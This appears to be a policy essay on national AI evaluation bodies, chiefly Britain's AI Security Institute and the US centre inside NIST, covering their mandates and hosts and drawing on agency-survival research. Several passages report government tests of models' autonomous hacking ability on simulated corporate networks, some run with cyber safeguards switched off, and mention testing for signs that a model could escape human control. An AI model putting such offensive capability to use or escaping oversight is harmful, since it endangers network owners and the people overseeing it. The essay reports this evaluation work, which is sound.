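# How Governments Build Technical AI Institutions, and Why Some Last

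## What national AI evaluation bodies are, and what it means for one to last

A national AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It gives ministers and officials a source of knowledge about the technology other than the companies that sell it. Britain and the United States both announced such bodies in November 2023, and a year later ten governments, counting the European Union as one, had formed a network of them. Most of these bodies cannot order a company to do anything, though one may also have regulatory powers. So far, some have grown and kept their work through changes of leader or party, while others have lost staff, directors or purpose, or have existed mostly in name.

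### Testing a model before release

Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the science ministry, opened as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. The UK government, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: to build and run tests of advanced models, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between developers, researchers and governments. The tests were to cover deliberate misuse (in hacking or biology, for example), harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and signs that a model might escape human control. Ministers wanted the state to do this because the companies that made the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, and nobody else could check the results. Tests that touch on national security also need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold.

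The AI Security Institute had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. In April 2026, for example, it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by the American developer Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts that Anthropic thought the model so dangerous that it launched a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software, and that sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating. A government without its own testers would have had to choose which side to trust.

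*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how staff at Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. They first gave it short exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". It succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. They then tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The staff estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

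The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, and left open how it would do against well-defended ones. However, the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so it would probably have scored better with a higher limit.

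Developers use such findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, issues advice to businesses. The AI Security Institute (2026) also wrote directly to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, and his office published the four-page letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems.

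The institute is not a regulator, because it cannot forbid, license or fine. The British government decided at the start that the institute would not certify any model as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. The April results did not oblige Anthropic to do anything. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is both a regulator and an evaluation body. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes an office that regulates the whole European AI market and also has a safety unit and a programme of model evaluations.

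A standards agency sets out how others should build or test things, and can do so without seeing an unreleased model. In practice, the line between setting standards and evaluating models is blurry. The United States put its institute inside its national standards agency, and some critics of the new institutes complain that they duplicate existing standards bodies. An advisory council is easier to distinguish from an evaluation body because it is a committee with no laboratory, whose members read evidence that others have gathered and make recommendations. A government that relies only on a council may get excellent advice without any of its own staff having tested the models.

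### From a British taskforce to a network of ten

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes the first wave, and say all three were technical government bodies that focused on the safety of advanced models and had no regulatory powers. By October 2024 the European Union, Singapore, Canada and France had comparable bodies or had announced them, ranging from a new regulator to a research centre with a new assignment.

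In November 2024 these seven, together with Australia, Kenya and South Korea, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American bodies had already done with theirs. All ten were still members in July 2026, when they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance on running evaluations.

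Membership in this network is weak evidence of what a body can do. When Araujo and colleagues surveyed the first wave in 2024, only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations, and Japan's institute had said it would do no research and development of its own. The gap has since narrowed. The American and British bodies have jointly tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists new papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes. But those papers discuss how evaluators should work and do not report tests of particular models.

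### State capacity, and what technical capacity adds

Political scientists use the term state capacity for a government's ability to carry out its decisions, as distinct from its wish or legal right to do so. The idea owes much to the sociologist Michael Mann, whose paper *The autonomous power of the state* (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without negotiating with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to carry out its decisions throughout society and across its territory. A Chinese emperor had almost unlimited despotic power but little means of enforcing his will on people far from the court. Ministers in a modern democracy can do far less without negotiation, but the tax office can assess and tax nearly everyone's income at source.

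Infrastructural power rests on practical techniques such as literacy, coinage, and weights and measures. Mann pointed out that these techniques develop in society at large and don't belong to the state alone. AI model testing has a similar history. It grew quickly in companies and a few non-profit groups in late 2022 and early 2023, and governments then hired people who knew how to do it. Mann also judged capitalist democracies to be strong against individuals and weak against dominant groups, and the few companies that own the leading models seem to be such a group. The British institute has no legal power to make them share a model and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

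In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) tried to make the idea measurable. He defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic, and tied this to Mann's infrastructural power. In his account, capacity consists of resources and the professionalism of the staff. His example is central banks in developing countries, which were far better run in the early twenty-first century than before the debt crises of the 1980s, partly because trained professionals by then staffed them.

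Fukuyama refused to measure a government by its results, since results also depend on the society around it. Pupils' test scores, for instance, depend more on family and friends than on what the school system provides. The same objection applies to evaluation bodies, since a year without an AI disaster may be due to careful developers or luck and so cannot show that the testers did their job.

He added a separate dimension, autonomy. An agency has more of it when its political masters give it fewer and broader instructions. Staff with too little autonomy have no room for judgment, while those with too much can set their own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy. The best amount depends on capacity, because more skilled staff can use more freedom well. By that reasoning, a body full of specialists should have a good deal of independence,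 but somebody else should still set its mandate.

Capacity also varies within a state. Fukuyama cites the "islands of excellence" in Brazil's government. One research team measured more than 300 federal agencies there separately because a national average would have hidden these islands. A country with an efficient tax office may still be unable to test an AI model. Several scholars objected that Fukuyama looked too much at governments and ignored governance by private actors, according to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013). The objection has some force in AI, where a state could buy tests from contractors or accept the developers' own, but the state would still need people able to judge whether those tests were good.

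Technical capacity is the ability to find out at first hand what a model can do. A government may have the law, the money and the officials to act against a dangerous model and still be unable to tell which model is dangerous. This capacity also goes out of date quickly, because models outgrow the tests. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute in May 2026, describes how quickly this was happening. In November 2025 the institute had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that figure to 4.7 months. Two newer models then beat that trend too, and did so well on the longest tasks in the institute's basic set that the set could barely measure them. One was Mythos Preview, which the institute tried in April in what its staff call "pre-deployment testing". A later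 version of it completed The Last Ones, a simulated network, in six of ten attempts, and also solved a second network that had defeated the earlier version.

The institute built harder networks. On 1 December 2026 it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, had solved the hardest network in every completed run. That network had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. If the institute had stopped developing its tests in April, it would have had little left to measure by December.

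### Four things that can last or fail separately

Saying that a body of this kind lasts can mean that its organisation, function, expertise or authority survives. The organisation is the administrative unit, with its name, head and budget line. The function is testing models and reporting the findings to decision-makers. The expertise lies in the staff who can do that work, and in the tools and habits they have built up. The authority is whatever makes developers cooperate and ministers listen, whether a legal power or a good reputation.

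Any one of these can go while the others stay. The British taskforce changed its name twice in 2023, and its work carried on. Authority can weaken while a body is otherwise in good health: Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September 2026 that the British institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, at a time when it was publishing new research every few weeks. (It did have results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so the door had not closed completely.)

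Durability means that a body keeps its function, expertise and authority over time. A body is hollowed out when it loses staff, output or independence but still formally exists.

A hypothetical case shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a mid-sized country opens an AI testing institute with 30 staff, 20 of them researchers, and informal agreements with three developers. In its second year, the staff find a serious flaw in a model before release, and the developer fixes it. Then the government changes. The new minister is indifferent to the institute and leaves its pay scales frozen while salaries at the companies rise. Twelve researchers leave within eighteen months, and the people who wrote the testing software are among the first to go. Their tests soon become too easy, and nobody left can write new ones, so the remaining staff summarise the safety reports that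 developers publish about their own models. One developer stops sharing models early because it gets nothing useful back, and the other two follow. The ministry starts to edit the institute's reports before publication. Eventually, officials with a question about a new model ask the company that made it instead of the institute. The institute still has its name, its director and its seat at international meetings, so a count of the world's AI institutes would still include it.

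Under this definition, an institute also lasts if a government folds it into a larger agency and the same people keep testing new models with the same access, since very little is lost besides the name. Lasting does not prove that a body does good work, because it can keep its staff, its access and the minister's attention while testing for the wrong dangers.

Setting up an evaluation body seems to be the easy part, since ten governments had done so, or at least announced one, within about a year of the Bletchley summit. Far fewer have a body that tests new models before release, employs people who can keep the tests hard enough, and has the attention of its head of government. Why do some governments get a body with all three, and keep it that way?

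## How often government bodies are closed, and what predicts it

The organisation is the easiest to track of the four things a body can lose, because governments publish lists of their bodies and remove the ones that close. Political scientists have used these lists to estimate how long public bodies last in the United States and Britain. AI evaluation bodies are too new to appear in the data, but anyone founding one can still learn how other public bodies have fared.

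Scholars used to think that government agencies hardly ever close. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman reported that only 27 of the 421 American agencies he had examined had closed. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman had looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, and so had missed every agency that opened and closed between those years. Lewis used the US government's official handbook to list 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 of them had closed by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure also given in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's short review of the article, although Lewis's abstract says 62%.

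### The termination hazard

A share like 59% is hard to use because it combines agencies that had fifty years in which to close with agencies that had two. Survival studies therefore use the termination hazard, which is the probability that a body open at the start of a year closes during that year. The average hazard is roughly the number of closures divided by the combined years that all the bodies were open. Lewis's main analysis had 251 closures in 6,477 agency-years, or about 3.9% a year.

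A body with a 3% chance of being closed each year has about a one in four chance of being closed within ten years (1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26%). If a hostile government holds office for four of those years and the yearly chance doubles to 6% during that time, the ten-year chance rises to about one in three (1 − 0.97⁶ × 0.94⁴ = 35%).

The same calculation is possible for two other groups of bodies. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) tracks 63 federal organisations from the New Deal years of President Franklin Roosevelt's first term (1933 to 1936) to 2007. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) covers 723 British arm's-length bodies, which do public work at some distance from ministers.

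| Bodies | Closed | Average hazard per year | Chance of lasting ten years at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies founded 1946–97 (Lewis) | 251 of 426 | 3.88% | 67% |
| New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 (Boin and colleagues) | 47 of 63 | 2.54% | 77% |
| British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 (Greasley and Hanretty) | 420 of 723 | 7.35% | 47% |

The last column assumes that the hazard is the same every year, which was far from true of the New Deal bodies. Slightly more than half of them lasted ten years, compared with the 77% that a constant hazard would give. Nineteen were gone within five years, and twenty lasted at least fifty. Those twenty added so many years without a closure that they lowered the average hazard.

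The British rate is high partly because Greasley and Hanretty counted more things as closure. They were interested in a body's reputation, so they included mergers, splits and other breaks in its identity. Read strictly, their rule would count the British AI institute, now on its fourth name, as having closed three times. Lewis did not count an agency that had merely changed its name or moved whole to another department. Nearly half of the British data also came from advisory bodies, which are easy to close because they often have little staff and no budget of their own. Civil Service World's *'Disruptive and damaging to morale'*, reporting on a study by the Institute for Government, a think tank, gives the number of advisory bodies as 500 in 2010 and just over 100 some twelve years later.

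None of the three groups closely matches an AI evaluation body. Lewis left out research institutions, purely advisory bodies and any office too small to be listed in the handbook, and a centre inside a standards agency might well be too small. Greasley and Hanretty included expert and advisory bodies but left out units inside ministries, so their data would not include the British institute. An annual risk of closure between 3% and 7% seems a reasonable starting point. At those rates, a body has a 48% to 74% chance of lasting ten years, and what follows is mostly about where in that range a given body might fall.

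### Who closes agencies, and when

Lewis argued that the political fight over an agency's creation continues after it opens, because opponents who failed to block it try to close it when they win power. He tested this with a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares each agency that closed with all the agencies still open at the same age. The model estimates how much each characteristic multiplies an agency's hazard, meaning its risk of closing at a given age if it has lasted that long. It treats agencies still open in 1997 as having survived until then, with their later fate unknown.

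Lewis found that a president from a different party than the one in office at the agency's founding raised the hazard by about 67%. When one party held both the presidency and Congress, the hazard was about twice as high as under divided government, because an agency's supporters then had no branch from which to defend it. The hazard rose most, by 236%, for an agency founded under one party's full control that later faced the other party's full control. If the body with a 3% annual hazard in the example above faced those conditions for four of its ten years, its chance of surviving all ten would fall to about 54%.

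Political hostility does not explain every closure. In Lewis's data, the risk of closure more than doubled in wartime, when presidents reorganised agencies to mobilise. Of the New Deal bodies that closed, 83% did so under a Democratic president and a Democratic Congress, the same party that had founded them. About half of the New Deal bodies were gone within twelve years, before there had been a Republican president or Congress to close them. Some were relief organisations whose work disappeared as the Depression ended. An unfriendly House of Representatives did seem to raise the risk for bodies that lasted long enough to face one, but a founder can't assume that a body is safe as long as the founding party stays in office.

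Age matters too, though scholars have disagreed about how. The older view was that an agency gains supporters over time, so it is most at risk just after it opens. Theories of agency design implied that the risk grows with age, because the founding coalition is strongest at the start and then breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that politicians cannot directly see whether a new agency is competent or does what they wanted, and learn mainly from occasional failures and scandals. Because closing an agency costs money and is practically irreversible, they wait until the evidence is bad enough. The risk of closure should therefore start near zero, rise as failures expose the bad agencies, and fall once most of those have been closed.

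They tested this on a trimmed version of Lewis's data, which excluded temporary agencies and in which 227 of 398 agencies had closed. The risk of closure did rise and then fall, but the timing of the peak is uncertain. Their abstract puts it at five years and their conclusion at twelve. One of their models showed no clear difference between years two and five, and even the difference between years one and five only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance. The British and American AI bodies turned three in November 2026, so if they follow the American pattern, they have entered the riskier years.

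Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the deficit was large, even though politicians nearly always justify closures as savings. They attribute this to the upfront costs of closing an agency (severance pay, relocation, a replacement to do the same work), which a government short of cash would rather avoid. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty found that high public debt raised the risk of closure for bodies in roughly their third to seventh years and lowered it for younger and older ones. Left-wing governments also reacted to debt more strongly than right-wing ones.

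### Can founders design a body to last?

Founders might try to protect a body from hostile successors by putting it out of their reach. Lewis found in his first article that agencies based on a statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as agencies based on an executive decision. His second article, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), looked at several ways Congress can insulate an agency from the president: founding it by law, exempting its budget from White House review, giving its leaders fixed terms, or requiring that they come from both parties.

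Agencies with any of these features tended to last longer. Statutory agencies were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely than others to survive fifteen years. Agencies exempt from White House budget review had an almost 60% chance of reaching fifty years, compared with 20% for the rest. Agencies whose leaders had fixed terms had a 35% chance, compared with 25% for the rest, though this result was weaker and passed only a lenient test. Agencies with a rule on party balance had more than twice the chance of those without one. Regulators had a 48% chance and other agencies 25%, which is not encouraging for a body that only tests and advises. All the fifty-year figures depend heavily on the model, because hardly any agency in the data was old enough to have reached that age.

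It is less clear that the design caused the long lives. An agency that many legislators want is more likely to be created by statute, and it might have lasted without one. Lewis controlled for the type of work and the political conditions at the founding, and the effects remained. But he had no measure of each agency's support among the groups it served, which he said would have been ideal. He explained the effects by assuming that insulated agencies stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them. He did not test this, because nobody has a measure of policy that works across hundreds of agencies.

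Boin and colleagues tested the idea more strictly by comparing New Deal bodies, which all began in the same crisis under the same president and party. This removes many of the differences that might confuse a comparison. They found that the effects of design reversed with age. Bodies outside the existing bureaucracy had a higher risk of closure than others for about their first five and a half years, and a lower risk after that. Bodies under a board or commission followed the same pattern, but the change came at about six and a half years. The researchers suggest that closeness to power helps protect a young organisation while it finds a way of working that others accept, but may harm it later.

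New Deal bodies with a founding law lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but the difference disappeared once the model allowed for other characteristics. A clause setting an end date had no clear effect either, and some bodies outlasted their end dates. With only 63 cases, a real effect could easily go undetected, so this is weak evidence against Lewis's finding. It does suggest that a founder who copies the features of fifty-year-old agencies may copy some that would have harmed those agencies when they were three years old.

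### Two British studies that seem to disagree

In Britain a single party usually controls both the government and Parliament, so a new government can close whichever bodies it wants. Lewis's reasoning therefore implies that changes of party should put government bodies at greater risk there than in the United States. Greasley and Hanretty expected this effect but found no evidence of it. They placed each government on a left-right scale using its budget speeches, then measured the distance between the current government and the one that had founded the body. A typical increase in that distance multiplied the hazard of closure by 1.001, though given statistical error the true effect could be a change of about 12% in either direction.

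The kind of body did matter. Bodies with executive powers and their own legal standing, as a group with departments that have no minister, had a hazard of closure 46% lower than advisory bodies. Regulators were about half as likely to close in a given year as bodies that existed to represent some group. Bodies set up for their expertise were also about 24% less likely to close than the representative ones, but that result is less certain.

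*The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. It found that ministers tried to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when an agency got a lot of media attention. Missing its targets did not make an agency more likely to be closed, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money from Parliament were somewhat less likely to be closed.

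The two teams studied different bodies. *Agencification in the UK* (James, Moseley and colleagues, 2011) cites a count of 1,148 semi-autonomous bodies in Britain, of several legal types. One type is the executive agency, a unit of a ministry that delivers a service, such as issuing licences, under its own chief executive. Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies because their purpose is efficiency, not independence from politicians. A minister who closes an executive agency is reorganising the ministry's own staff, whereas a minister who closes an independent regulator may need a new law and will have to explain to investors or the public why the promise of independence no longer holds.

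They also measured different changes. British ministers change every couple of years, usually within the same party. When one Conservative minister replaces another, their positions on a left-right scale barely differ, but the new minister may still want to close bodies the predecessor created. The party in power changed only once between 1985 and 2008, in 1997, so Greasley and Hanretty had only one case from which to judge the effect of a change of party. They also suggest that British governments may not build their own preferences into new bodies, may hold back from closing bodies for fear that the other side will retaliate later, or may find that bodies adapt to a new government without being closed.

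So both findings can be true. The British AI institute is a directorate of the science ministry, which makes it more like an executive agency than an independent regulator, and a new minister from the same party could threaten it as much as a new government. Good test results would probably not be enough to protect it, especially if the minister had never quite understood its purpose. According to Civil Service World, the Institute for Government found that this was the case when ministers scrapped the Audit Commission, Public Health England and the UK Border Agency.

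### The Office of Technology Assessment

The nearest precedent for an AI evaluation body is probably the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress founded in 1972 to advise it on the technical and scientific effects of laws and government programmes. Like most of the AI bodies, it had expert staff and no power over anyone. It closed after 23 years despite its formal protections. It had its own statute, the Technology Assessment Act, and a governing board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. As part of the legislative branch, it was also on Lewis's list of agencies exempt from White House budget review, the group with an almost 60% chance of lasting fifty years.

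The Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government, and in 1995 they ended the OTA's funding. Their leaders described this as a saving in Congress's own budget. Carpenter and Lewis add that many Republicans resented the office for having moved into subjects beyond its original charter, such as health care. The Democratic majority had allowed this for years. The OTA lost its funding after a change of majority, without the kind of great scandal or failure that usually features in theories of agency death.

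The protections for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) failed because most of them, such as its exemption from White House review, limited the president's influence, while the threat came from Congress, which had founded the office and funded it every year. Congress closed the OTA by ending its appropriations and did not have to repeal any law. The Technology Assessment Act is still in force, so a later Congress could revive the office by funding it and appointing a board. None has done so, and by now it would be impossible to recover the staff and their working habits. A statute makes an AI body harder to abolish, but a body that depends on yearly appropriations could still close the same way.

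### What counts of closures leave out

In the same year, Congress also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, and most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis counts this and the end of the OTA as one closure each, although the Service kept most of its staff and the OTA kept none. When an agency in the data closes, the government usually hands its functions to another one. Some closures are even victories for an agency's supporters, as when the government replaced four narcotics agencies with the larger Drug Enforcement Administration. The hazards above therefore overstate how often governments stop doing something.

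Counts of closures also miss any body that loses its function but stays open. Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge in a footnote that budget cuts can leave an agency "effectively dead", and they name the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Interstate Commerce Commission as possible cases. They set the problem aside because they say it is rare and often comes shortly before formal closure, but they give no count to support this. It may be true of large agencies with thousands of staff and legal duties, but a small testing body can lose its function through resignations alone.

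A government body can change substantially without being closed, as Britain's Food Standards Agency did. Labour founded it in 2000 after a decade of food scares, and after the 2010 election the press reported that the new coalition government might abolish it. The agency survived, but ministers took back its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food was accurately described. When horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those reforms. Greasley and Hanretty, who describe the case, note that reforms short of abolition can be important. A survival study would record only that the agency opened in 2000 and still existed.

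*Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed this literature and found that studies used different definitions, methods and hypotheses, which makes their results hard to combine. It proposed that researchers study the transitions an organisation goes through. For AI bodies, that would mean recording each year how many technical staff they have, which models they test before release and whether anyone outside the ministry sees the results. Nobody has such figures for a large number of agencies, so the base rate for hollowing out is unknown. Even a modest rate would matter. If a body had a 3% risk of closing each year and another 3% risk of losing its function while it stayed open, its chance of still doing its job after ten years would be 54%, compared with the 74% that a count of closures would suggest.

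## Choosing a host for the body

Most AI evaluation bodies are part of a larger public organisation, their host, which may be a ministry, an agency, a research institute or a university. A body inherits most of its host's rules on appointing a director, hiring staff and publishing results, and it may need a new host if that one closes. On 22 July 2026, Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science ministry that had housed the AI Security Institute since 2023. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the rest of government. Two days later, the government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new office that also includes 10 Downing Street. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed the abolished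 ministry as its host.

### The forms in use

No existing kind of organisation is an obvious host for such a body. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a late-2024 paper from the think tank CSIS, points out that a single government body rarely combines research, product testing and writing guidance. A university is suited to the research, a standards agency to the guidance, and a security agency to some of the tests. Governments have chosen quite different hosts.

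Britain and Canada put their institutes inside ministries, though Canada funds much of its research outside government through grants. The American centre is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement laboratory in the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Office belongs to the European Commission's department for digital policy. Japan put its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry, and South Korea put its institute in ETRI, a large public institute for electronics research. Singapore gave the job to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had received $37 million in setup funding in 2022, according to Araujo and colleagues.

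France and India spread the work over several organisations. The French institute, INESIA, coordinates existing laboratories and agencies and is not a separate legal entity. Two of its members, the metrology laboratory LNE and the computing institute Inria, had already announced a joint programme on AI evaluation in May 2024, as CSIS reported. India's institute is a hub run from the electronics and IT ministry, and universities and other partner institutions do the research.

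| Body and host | Who appoints the head | Whose personnel rules apply | Who can publish | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: directorate of a ministry, now at the centre of government | The host ministry | Civil service, with exceptions | The institute, under its own name | The Prime Minister |
| United States: unit of NIST | The Commerce Secretary | Federal civil service | The centre, through NIST | The Commerce Secretary |
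| European Union: department of the Commission | The Commission | EU civil service | The Commission | The Commission, though its legal duties would remain |
| Japan: government-affiliated agency | The agency, with its ministry | The agency's own | The institute, through the agency | The government |
| South Korea: public research institute | ETRI, with the science ministry | ETRI's own | ETRI's researchers | The science ministry |
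| Singapore: university centre | The university | The university's own | The university's researchers | The university, or the government by ending its funding |
| France: coordination of laboratories | No single employer; the government steers it | Each member's own | Each member, or all jointly | The government, or members by withdrawing |
| India: hub with partners | The IT ministry | The ministry's for the hub, each partner's for the rest | The ministry and the partners | The IT ministry |
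| Canada: ministry office with outside grants | The innovation ministry | Federal public service; universities' for grant-holders | The ministry, and grant-holders for their own work | The government |

The rows outside Britain and the United States are based on each host's ordinary rules when governments set these bodies up in 2024 and 2025, and a government can vary such rules by agreement. In most rows, the people who appoint the head, or their superiors, could also close the body. The European AI Office is different because a law gives it tasks that somebody in the Commission would still have to do if the office closed. In the United States, NIST notified the congressional subcommittees that fund it of a reorganisation in April 2026, so legislators would probably hear of a plan to close the centre, though they would not necessarily get a vote on it.

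### How close to the head of government

It makes sense to choose the host first because that choice limits the others. A university centre, for example, can't also be a unit of the prime minister's office.

Britain has gone furthest in tying its institute to the centre of government. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She could therefore take test results she knew at first hand straight to the Prime Minister. The institute also had an ally higher up in its host, Ollie Ilott, who had once led the institute. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that he would run the Prime Minister's new AI unit.

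Ties like these depend on a few people. When Leung stepped back for personal reasons, the institute lost its full-time technology chief and Burnham lost an AI adviser on the same day. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the taskforce, which presumably limited the loss.

When a body close to the leader fails, it is usually because the leader's other aims crowd out the testing. The AI Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, and the UK government mentioned the institute in only one sentence near the end of its announcement. An early sign would be evaluators spending their time helping ministries adopt AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warned against this in November 2026. They called the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and thought the institute should leave deploying AI in the public sector to others.

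Moving closer to the leader also has drawbacks. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop argued that breaking up the science ministry was a mistake. The ministry was just over three years old and had only recently recovered from the disruption of being set up. Reorganisations on this scale can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, pay alignment and lost productivity. The AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments, neither of which contains the Government Digital Service, the unit that builds the state's online services.

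Dunlop added that the Digital Service had once been based in the Cabinet Office and struggled to change how other ministries worked. That is a good reason to doubt that the centre can push ministries into adopting AI, but it is weaker evidence about a testing body. The Digital Service needed other ministries to rebuild their systems, whereas the institute mainly needs developers to share their models and ministers to read its findings.

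The American centre began much further from the head of government. Its director answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the President. The typical failure at that distance is neglect, and an early sign is an acting head who already has another full-time job. In July 2026 the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Raman had started that job less than three weeks before. The Commerce Department said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks.

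Sixteen weeks later, Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) described a centre that had no head, published no reports and was coming under closer White House control. A large host can supply an acting director the same day, which is useful in an emergency but also makes it easier to leave the post empty.

### Scientific independence

A host protects scientific independence if the staff can choose their own tests and publish an unwelcome result without risking their jobs. Universities and public research institutes do this best, because they employ people to publish and a minister cannot easily dismiss a professor. They typically fail by becoming irrelevant, with researchers who write good papers about how to evaluate models but cannot tell officials what a particular new model can do. An early sign of this is a growing list of papers on method with no results for new models. The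 recent papers from the Singaporean, Canadian and French bodies fit that description, though there are few of them and the bodies may have run tests they did not publish.

The American experience suggests that a standards agency's reputation for careful measurement does not protect a small unit inside it, even though that reputation makes the agency seem a good compromise as a government host. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*), and later much of its senior staff, including the head of AI safety (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and gave it a new list of tasks in June 2025.

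The U.S. Department of Commerce's press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, kept the centre in NIST and preserved its evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. But it also gave the centre the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is a job for trade negotiators. A task like this, which no measurement scientist would have asked for, is an early sign of trouble in a standards agency. The list of tasks has been stable since then, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeated it almost word for word in November 2026, with "SI" in place of "AI".

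Inside a ministry, officials who answer to the minister may end up deciding what the scientists work on. Britain's AI Security Institute addresses this risk by having two heads. *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, describes an organisation of about 200 people under a director and a chief research officer of equal rank. The director leads on policy, national security and operations, and the chief research officer leads on scientific direction. A director who wanted to drop an awkward line of research would have to persuade the chief research officer rather than give an order. The arrangement does not protect research from the minister, because both heads work for the minister.

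No choice of host guarantees independence from the AI companies. Araujo and colleagues reported a criticism that the first institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. The American centre's position is especially awkward because it examines industry's products while also serving as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

### Speed of setting up

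The quickest way to set up a body is to give an existing organisation a new title, as Singapore did in May 2024 when it designated the Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute. A new unit inside a ministry or agency takes longer. Britain took seven months to get from its first taskforce to its institute. The American institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million within a year of its announcement, according to Araujo and colleagues. A body with legal powers takes the longest. The European Union was already designing an institution for AI in 2021, but the AI Office didn't start work until early 2024.

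Speed matters because models change within months, but the fastest ways to set up a body add the least capacity to test them. A government that designates a centre or announces a network of laboratories immediately gets a name and a seat at international meetings, but it may get no new testers. The typical failure is a coordinating body with no employees of its own. Each member laboratory pays its own researchers and has its own priorities, so the shared work gets whatever time is left over. If a developer offered early access to a model for ten days, the coordinator would have to ask several directors to release their people, and any of them could refuse.

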